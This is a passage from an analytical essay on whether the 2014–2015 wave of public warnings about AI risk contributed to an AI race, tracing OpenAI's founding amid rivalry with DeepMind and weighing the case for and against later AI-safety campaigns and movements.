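By November, the plan was for OpenAI's bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI has also published. Musk thought that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

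### Competing with DeepMind

The launch set off a contest for researchers almost at once. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. A day after the announcement, the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked the staff to ignore outside offers. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked whether to raise pay again. Musk told him to do whatever it took, because without the best researchers they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

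Musk was alarmed by how close DeepMind might be to success. He thought its chance was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He wrote that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them, and he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. As people who feared a race would expect, someone who had warned about the dangers of AI was hurrying to build it because he feared a rival.

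Musk also distrusted DeepMind's intentions. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* also attributes to him the phrase that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but those words come from an email in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described Musk's fear back to him. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AI out of one man's hands. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear, but added that it would be foolish to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator instead.

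In the race model this would count as high enmity, where a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster will accept a lot of risk to prevent it.

Six days after OpenAI launched with a promise of openness, the blog Slate Star Codex objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which imagined a country that worries about an atomic monopoly and therefore sends every household instructions for building a bomb. In January an unnamed correspondent sent the essay to Musk. Sutskever replied to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing it helped recruitment in the short term. Musk answered, "Yup." The founders had considered the objection, but their reply did not address how an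 extra competitor affects a race.

### Warnings, private conversations and Google

In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's non-profit mission. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported his testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk said this was "the reason OpenAI exists". Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he wasn't taking the dangers seriously. Courthouse News reported that the remark made Musk worry about Google's lead in AI.

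The jury found unanimously in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, DW reported.

Musk's story helped his case because it presented OpenAI as a charitable response to a reckless company. According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyer implied during cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in charge. But emails from 2015 and 2016, written years before the trial, support his main point that OpenAI was a response to Google. Altman named Google in his first message, and Musk repeatedly brought up DeepMind.

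The date of the quarrel matters more for judging the publicity. Musk placed it in 2015, but readers of the email collection noted that his biographer, Walter Isaacson, dated it to 2013. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reports that Musk also invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk was arguing with Page about humanity's survival a year before *Superintelligence* came out and before anyone had published a famous warning. If Musk is right, the quarrel came after he had publicly compared AI to a demon, and his reputation as an alarmist may have helped provoke it.

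Rivalry with Google is the best-documented cause of OpenAI's founding. It explains why the founders built a laboratory instead of paying for research or lobbying for laws. It doesn't fully explain the founding, though, because many rich people disliked Google's power without thinking that its AI might end the world.

The founders also needed to believe that AI was extremely dangerous, and they could have come to believe this through public sources or private conversations. Altman's case is the better evidence for the influence of publicity. He praised Bostrom's book and mentioned the recent discussion of the dangers a few months before he wrote to Musk. But he had also studied AI at Stanford, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in unexpected ways. He knew Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser well enough to send them drafts, and he could have heard the same argument privately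 from any of them.

The publicity explains even less about Musk. He gave the best-known warnings himself, so they can't be what alarmed him. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on how efforts to reduce the danger had backfired, traces his concern to the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which could have reached him without press coverage. He knew Hassabis and Page personally, advised CSER, and spoke at the closed meeting in San Juan. People working quietly would have tried to persuade someone like him before almost anyone else.

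If Bostrom had shown his manuscript only to a few dozen influential people and every reporter had ignored the subject, Musk would probably still have read it, quarrelled with Page and distrusted DeepMind. Altman might have come across the argument later, or been less confident that others would support him. OpenAI, or something much like it, could easily have been founded anyway.

Publicity probably did more for the laboratory once it existed. Musk wanted a simple announcement for the general public because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and he also wanted it to attract researchers. Altman reported that his recruits were joking about DeepMind's offers, saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That moral appeal would have been weaker for researchers who had never heard that AI might be dangerous, and by late 2015 most had heard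 it. But some of the important ones had also heard it privately, including Sutskever, whom Musk and Altman most wanted to recruit and who had been at the San Juan meeting.

The wave also helped OpenAI indirectly by influencing funders. Open Philanthropy had become interested in AI risk partly because of the book and the conference, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, not much less than Musk's total. Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board, where he could press for safety.

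### The case that the warnings backfired

Yudkowsky made the harshest accusation in 2021, when he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances of survival and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, addressed his accusation.

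In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky recalled a conference on the risk of an AI disaster that Musk had attended, and his own hope that powerful people were finally going to act. OpenAI came out of the conference, and he considered it close to the worst possible response. He thought Musk had misunderstood the problem. The founders were afraid that a secretive elite would control AI, whereas Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how to control it at all. Borrowing Musk's own image, he said the plan to spread the technology widely amounted to putting the means of summoning a demon in every home. He argued that if a system's safety depended on strict limits, anyone with a copy could remove them, so wider access would only give more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

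The conference he described was almost certainly San Juan, which excluded reporters. If his account of OpenAI's origins is right, it weakens the case for quiet persuasion at least as much as the case for publicity, because the organisers brought a powerful man together with the best-informed people in the field and he left with the wrong plan.

Yudkowsky suggested that publicity was partly to blame because Musk's friends had begun to call him a Luddite, so Musk chose a project that sounded open and favourable to technology. If he was right, ridicule helped to cause a race, although the fear of ridicule and the fear of a race seem to conflict. But the emails contain no sign of this motive. ITIF's Luddite Award can't have prompted the project, since Altman and Musk had been planning the laboratory for more than six months when ITIF published its nominees.

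One participant in the LessWrong discussion listed more specific harms. OpenAI had become a second leading laboratory, so there were now two to coordinate instead of one. It had encouraged the belief that researchers should publish everything, which would make it harder for a laboratory to withhold something dangerous. It had also shown other companies what to build by publishing its work on large language models, including evidence that they improved predictably as they grew. This last harm is the most convincing, because a published method stays available even if the laboratory later becomes cautious. The participant conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared eventually, and thought it would have been just as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

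### Replies to the charge

The simplest reply to the claim that the publicity started the race is that DeepMind was founded to build general AI in 2010, before the celebrity warnings. Its founders cared enough about the dangers to demand an ethics board when they sold it to Google. But the existence of one laboratory does not show that adding a second, OpenAI, was harmless. DeepMind's early start also undermines the case for silence. By one account, Yudkowsky has admitted that his efforts helped bring both laboratories into existence, and before 2014 those efforts reached a small circle of enthusiasts and technologists.

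Other companies would have competed with DeepMind sooner or later. Brockman's notes from February 2016 show how much they were already willing to pay AI researchers. One researcher was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and another had a verbal offer from Facebook of around $1.25 million. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Some of these offers may have been attempts to outbid OpenAI, but a two-month-old non-profit can't have created a market that large on its own. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical" that spring and said the idea that AI was a huge danger seemed far-fetched, so the warnings evidently weren't his reason for building AI.

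Commercial pressure soon changed OpenAI too. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Altman told him that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion. Ten years later, OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). That defence supports both sides, because it suggests that anyone trying to build advanced AI would have needed commercial money, but also shows OpenAI giving up part of its original design to keep up with a rival.

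Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One was sceptical that it would have lasted six years even without OpenAI, and another thought the race was already out of control, with competitors nobody knew about. Their doubts seem right about the large technology companies, which had never agreed to go slowly, but less convincing about the small group who knew each other from San Juan. DeepMind's founders and Musk had sat in the same sessions there in January 2015, and by December they were bidding against each other for staff.

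A different defence is that open competitors are easier to trust. One commenter compared this to the treaties that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear weapons. A laboratory that knows its rivals will publish can pause, because it will be able to catch up. The race model seems to contradict this, since in most cases the race gets more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, but the model leaves out treaties. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to reach. Information helps if the teams are trying to make a deal but usually hurts if they are only trying to win, and in early 2016 Musk was trying to win.

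OpenAI also employed people who worked on safety, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an essay by a former MIRI researcher, argues for less hostility towards the company and judges that it has reduced the danger overall. Someone else in the debates over Yudkowsky's charge thought it much better to have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead than a bank or a company with no interest in safety.

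The benefit depends on what those researchers would otherwise have done. DeepMind would probably have hired some of them, as one of OpenAI's critics pointed out. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which also builds advanced AI, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. The founders of each new laboratory thought they would handle the technology better than the people already building it. Some of them may have been right, but each laboratory added another competitor.

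### Governments

Before 2014, people who worried about a race worried mainly about states, whose officers might hear of AI's power and hurry to build it first. China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 is the obvious place to look for such reasoning. In it, the State Council set out to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted the core industry to be worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030.

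The timing fits a commercial and technical explanation better than one based on Musk's or Hawking's warnings. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Go has enormous prestige in China, and two professors who had advised the government said that Lee's defeat made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Baidu and other Chinese companies were also investing heavily by then. The plan names risks such as lost jobs, threats to privacy and disruption to society, and it would be strange for officials to focus on these if Bostrom's book had led them to race.

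AlphaGo came from a laboratory that predates the wave, so the publicity deserves little blame for AlphaGo's effect on China. American policy may have had some influence on the Chinese plan, which came nine months after the White House called AI important to the economy in October 2016, but the White House had set aside fears of superintelligence.

Other governments gave similar reasons for their plans. In March 2017 the Canadian government, afraid of losing talent to American companies, announced a national AI strategy with C$125 million to train and keep researchers in a field Canadian universities had helped create. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. His claim is closer to what the officers at West Point had in mind and resembles Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage, but Putin could have got it from AlphaGo, his generals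 or many other sources.

From what is known, the warnings contributed very little to national strategies. Secret military plans could show otherwise, and officials impressed by a warning might not have said so in a public document. A lack of evidence is therefore less conclusive for states than it would be for OpenAI, whose founders' private emails are available.

### How strong each link is

The argument that publicity caused a race needs several things to be true, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

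| Link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The book and the public discussion influenced Altman | Fairly strong |
| The publicity influenced Musk | Weak |
| Fear of dangerous AI in Google's hands led both men to found OpenAI | Strong |
| No similar laboratory would have appeared soon without the publicity | Weak |
| OpenAI intensified competition | Strong for hiring, moderate for the pace of AI as a whole |
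| The warnings led governments to race | Very weak |

The publicity caused harm by leading to OpenAI only if three claims are all true, which can be unlikely even when each claim is moderately likely. As an illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that Altman would not have proposed a laboratory without the wave. If he would not have, suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have founded a similar one within a few years and, if nobody would have, a 70% chance that OpenAI made AI more dangerous overall. The chance that the publicity caused harm in this way is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. Someone who thinks Altman would have acted anyway would make the first figure much lower.

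Even a 21% chance that the warnings made a catastrophe more likely would be serious, and it could outweigh a good deal of respectable research. The race effect is the only one of the six fears that might have come true on a scale large enough to outweigh everything the wave achieved.

But it is a poor argument for quiet work in particular. OpenAI grew out of a book, private emails, an argument between friends and a closed conference, and its founders Musk and Altman were the sort of people advocates of quiet work most wanted to reach. Keeping the subject out of the newspapers would not have prevented OpenAI. Someone would also have had to keep the warnings from Musk and Altman, or persuade them that believing the warnings was no reason to build the technology they feared.

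## Whether the lesson applies to later publicity

The silence that some people favoured before 2014 is no longer possible, because AI risk is now discussed in newspapers, elections and legislatures. The 2014–2015 wave of publicity is useful today mainly as a guide to later campaigns, and it is a good one only if they work the same way.

### What has to stay the same

A result should hold in a new place if the conditions that produced it are present there, even if the two places differ in other ways. John Snow found that contaminated water was spreading cholera in London, so cleaner water should save lives in any city where people drink sewage. Changing the water company would achieve little in a city that already has clean wells, even if the city otherwise resembled London.

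The wave did not turn AI researchers in general against safety work, for at least two possible reasons. If they found the concern sensible, they should stay friendly through later campaigns too. If they stayed friendly because the open letter did not require them to give anything up, a campaign to halt their work could turn them against safety work. The respected signatories and the mild request came together in January 2015, so that episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

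Some illustrative figures show how much this matters. Suppose the evidence from 2014–2015 lowers someone's probability that publicity causes a backlash from 50% to 20%. A new campaign begins, and they see a 40% chance that it works like the old one. If it doesn't, the old episode is no help and they go back to 50%. Their probability of a backlash this time is:

(0.4 × 20%) + (0.6 × 50%) = 38%

More than half of the reassurance has gone, although nothing has cast doubt on what happened in 2015.

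### How the conditions changed

The two best-known public warnings of 2023 were a letter and a one-sentence statement. In March, FLI published the letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, along with hundreds of scientists and other public figures.

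| | 2014–2015 | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI could visibly do | Play simple games, suggest the next word | Hold conversations, write essays and code | Work alone on long tasks |
| What campaigners wanted | More research | A six-month pause; priority for extinction risk | New laws, or a worldwide halt |
| Prominent supporters | Hawking, Musk, senior AI researchers | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies | Scientists, protesters and politicians |
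| Party politics | Almost none | Joint forums for senators of both parties | An industry network funds candidates |

The 2015 warnings were about general AI, which nobody had built. It had hurt no one, and few voters had used anything like it, so an official could agree that the warning was interesting and do nothing, much as the White House did in 2016. People can now judge the technology for themselves, which makes the danger easier to imagine, but they may also not want to give the technology up.

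The industry also had little reason to fight safety advocates in 2015, when the whole safety field spent about $3.3 million and was asking for research grants. That has changed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, describes the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The network started with more than $100 million to support candidates who shared its pro-AI agenda. Its backers included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

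The requests changed even more. In December 2022, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, still had to argue that people who feared AI should at least consider trying to slow it down. Less than eighteen months later, MIRI (2024) announced that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Researchers could sign the 2015 letter and continue their work, but many of them will have to work on something else if MIRI succeeds.

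Prestige is the condition that changed least. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more famous now than they were in 2015, and in 2023 they warned the public about AI risk themselves instead of leaving it to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The supporters are more mixed, however, and a campaign that includes street protesters can't choose its representatives the way the organisers of the 2015 San Juan conference chose their guests.

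### The lessons people drew

For several years after the wave, most people in AI safety continued to avoid public outreach. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Freitas-Groff (2017) described the predominant view that only research was useful for now and that even outreach to elites should wait. When he asked whether public outreach might help, one answer was that nobody knew how to make AI safe yet, so campaigners would have no policy to ask for. He still wasn't convinced that outreach would do harm, but he began to see why it might be a bad idea.

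The San Juan conference seemed to support this caution. The private meeting had led to a letter signed by senior researchers, while the headlines had drawn complaints from Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng. People who favoured quiet work also argued that openly trying to slow AI down would antagonise researchers and probably fail, whereas allies in the field could make safety research respectable.

But this interpretation credits only the conference. Holden Karnofsky changed his mind partly because a best-selling book prompted critics to speak up, and press coverage advertised FLI's grant competition. The episode was good evidence for engaging with researchers but much weaker evidence for avoiding everybody else, since the publicity had not done most of the harm people expected.

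The drawbacks of caution became a matter of debate in 2023, when ChatGPT drew many journalists and politicians to the subject. In an online discussion that summer, one participant asked why the alignment community had been so unprepared. Its members had had ten years or more to write plain explanations for the public, train speakers, make contacts in government and prepare answers to the obvious objections.

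Several people answered that there had been too few of them. Someone who had worked at FHI recalled that in 2019 colleagues expected a damaging quarrel between researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about extinction. They had ideas for preventing it, such as visiting each other's conferences, but nobody had time. Others said people around MIRI had resisted mass persuasion because they feared it would lower the standard of discussion.

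Part of the case for quiet work rested on a forecast about how advanced AI would arrive, and that forecast turned out to be wrong. Many people had expected a small team, or even one brilliant programmer, to make a sudden breakthrough in a basement, where voters and regulators could do little about it. This was close to Yudkowsky's argument in 2008 that a single careful team might settle everything. The leading systems instead came from a few large companies with enormous computing bills, and governments can find and regulate such companies.

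Some participants rejected the question. They thought the publicity of 2023 had gone remarkably well, with sympathetic articles, famous signatories and British government money for safety research, and they credited the years of patient work before it. Others warned against judging in hindsight, since a plan written in 2015 might have prepared people for the wrong kind of AI.

The hindsight objection is fair, but it is a better defence of avoiding publicity than of failing to prepare for it. Somebody could have drafted a popular book or a model law in private without risking ridicule, a backlash or a race. So even a strong supporter of quiet work could consider the lack of preparation a mistake.

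### What experts said afterwards

*Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about the movement's biggest mistakes. Three said the movement had underestimated the chance of winning public support and getting policies passed. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore, who later ran the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that technical people had wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work.

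Three of the 17 interviewees held this view, but the interviewer did not ask everybody about it, so the other 14 did not necessarily disagree. Eight thought the movement had been too insular, and six thought it could communicate better, though they disagreed about how. Four thought some advocates were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Ben Cottier said the movement should have been better prepared for AI risk becoming mainstream.

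The sample was small and unrepresentative. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions and could not arrange an interview with anyone from MIRI, which several of the experts criticised. The results are evidence that some experienced insiders regretted the caution, but they can't show how common that regret was.

MIRI itself changed course, explaining in its January 2024 strategy update that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky had been *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had opened a Senate forum by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI also had less hope that technical research would succeed in time, so it changed course partly because it thought its older plan was failing. One staff member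 disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Nate Soares went further in 2025, arguing in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that many people who understood the danger had been hiding their real opinions and that this had probably done harm. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to write openly about extinction, but they didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary business regulation and couldn't see why anyone would respond to a threat of extinction with annual paperwork.

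Soares admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. He had better evidence from the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. His friend was impressed but pointed out that even if frankness worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

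The same objection applies more strongly to 2015. The more seriously people take the prospect of very capable AI, the more seriously they seem to take its risks, and few politicians took that prospect seriously before ChatGPT. A mass campaign in 2016 might have reached people who had no reason to believe it. Caution in those years could therefore have done less harm than its critics now think.

### Too much success, too soon

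Another worry was that the publicity of 2023 had worked too well. One writer, who shared the concern about extinction, supposed that dangerous AI was more than ten years away. By 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. They would remember the presidents and professors who had warned of extinction, compare them to the people who had predicted in the 1970s that industrial society would collapse, and stop listening just as the real danger approached. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would be especially hard to persuade again.

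The writer wanted people to say clearly that the timing was uncertain, and to cooperate with researchers who studied AI's present harms and might soon look like the ones who had been right. He did not conclude that the warnings had been wrong. A reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things during those ten years, so the public would not decide that the fuss had been about nothing. Someone else expected the opposite, because people who benefit from a product every day tend to assume it is safe.

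So far the first reply looks better. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, and most Americans are still uneasy about where it is heading. But the prediction assumed slow progress towards dangerous AI, so it remains mostly untested. The argument also applies to the wave, whose most famous warnings came eight years before ChatGPT. If early warnings made people lose patience, the public should have been harder to convince in 2023, and it does not seem to have been.

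The present dispute is about whether AI safety should become a mass movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, from September 2025, is the most detailed case against it. He argued that AI safety lacks a stable demand because the right policy changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, they would have had to tell their followers a few years later that the goal was out of date, and followers often treat a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths, unlike reductions in extinction risk, can be counted. Leicht expected an AI safety movement to drift towards jobs, the environment or general dislike of technology companies.

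Leicht also thought organisers could spoil the support they already had. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, after the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped lead the opposition. The senators believed ordinary voters were angry. Leicht argued that if a well-funded safety organisation had arranged the voters' telephone calls, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them as artificial. A reckless protester could also damage the reputation of experts who had nothing to do with him.

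Supporters of a movement reply that the quiet strategy no longer has time to work. Insiders helped obtain President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the organiser Alex McCoy argued that Congress would act on AI anyway and that organised groups would decide what it did. The article also cites a poll in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so campaigners may need allies with other priorities to get that risk discussed at all. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against the concentration of power, built through unions, churches and town meetings.

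Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks radicals can help or harm moderates. Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular, but they drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly separate, but he doubts they would here, because the same donors would probably fund both.

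However, safety groups could not keep AI out of electoral politics by staying quiet. By April 2026, ahead of that November's midterm elections, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer. Leicht's advice might still protect the experts' reputations, but it would leave the industry with fewer organised opponents.

### The six fears at a larger scale

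The risk of ridicule looks like a weaker reason for quiet work than it did even in 2015, when the press had already begun to take AI risk seriously. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices, as Transformer reported. Some embarrassment remains, since members of Congress who liked their book had kept quiet about it the year before. Individual campaigners can still look absurd without making the subject too embarrassing to study.

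Public alarm looks stronger. Monmouth's polls had already shown worry rising by 2023, and an NBC News poll that Transformer cited in 2026 found that voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Hollywood writers have also gone on strike over the use of AI, and local communities have protested against data centres. Those disputes are mostly about jobs and neighbourhoods, so little of this action can be attributed to warnings about extinction. A March 2026 protest against the AI race itself, outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew a couple of hundred people at most.

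A few people have acted violently. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written online about existential risk. PauseAI, whose discussion server he had used, condemned the attack. One arrest is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, and Transformer pointed out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence one might have expected. But nothing comparable followed the 2014–2015 wave, and a much larger audience will include more unstable people even if the warnings are no more inflammatory.

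Premature regulation is harder to judge. Publicity can evidently bring government action faster than it did in 2015. Biden's order came only seven months after the pause letter, though ChatGPT was another obvious cause. But much of that action has been easy to block or undo. Biden's order was revoked, SB 1047 was vetoed, and Transformer reported that by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. The Senate's vote that year protected the states' power to regulate AI but created no federal rules.

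The part of the fear about speed looks stronger than it did in 2015, but the part about ignorance looks weaker. Specialists have had years to study real systems, and many want rules. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, cited in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Leicht's point about changing technology is still a good reason to expect some detailed rules to become outdated.

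Researcher backlash has become more likely because the requests are no longer mild. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun were on the same side in 2015, but when California considered SB 1047 in 2024, Hinton and Bengio supported it and LeCun opposed it. Even among the 17 safety experts, three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake and only one favoured it. This is more a split than a general backlash, and several of the most respected researchers support the warnings. But it fits Karnofsky's 2016 expectation that hostility would come with regulation, an expectation the 2014–2015 wave could not test.

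Dilution has probably grown most. The relabelled work of 2015 involved small grants to universities. AI companies now employ many people to work on safety, and much of what makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade, and that the distinction between their work and ordinary AI development lost most of its meaning as a result. If that is right, the safety label now covers work that may increase the danger, which is worse than wasting a grant.

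The race effect has changed because companies can now see from AI revenue that the technology could be powerful, and no longer need to hear it from a philosopher. Musk signed the pause letter and launched xAI in the same year, but he had already been worried about AI for a decade, so the new warnings are very unlikely to have given him the idea of starting the company.

Governments are the greater concern. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that campaigners who convince Washington that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful will get a military programme instead of a halt. He recalled that when he asked MIRI's director in 2013 whether warnings might speed up AI, the director said this was entirely plausible. His recollection suits his argument, but Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay confirms that the worry was familiar at the time.

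His prediction also has some support from an answer Vice-President J. D. Vance gave in an interview. After Vance had read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario about losing control of AI, the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The officers and cadets at West Point had reasoned the same way in 2010, but they were discussing a hypothetical machine and had no say over whether anyone built it.
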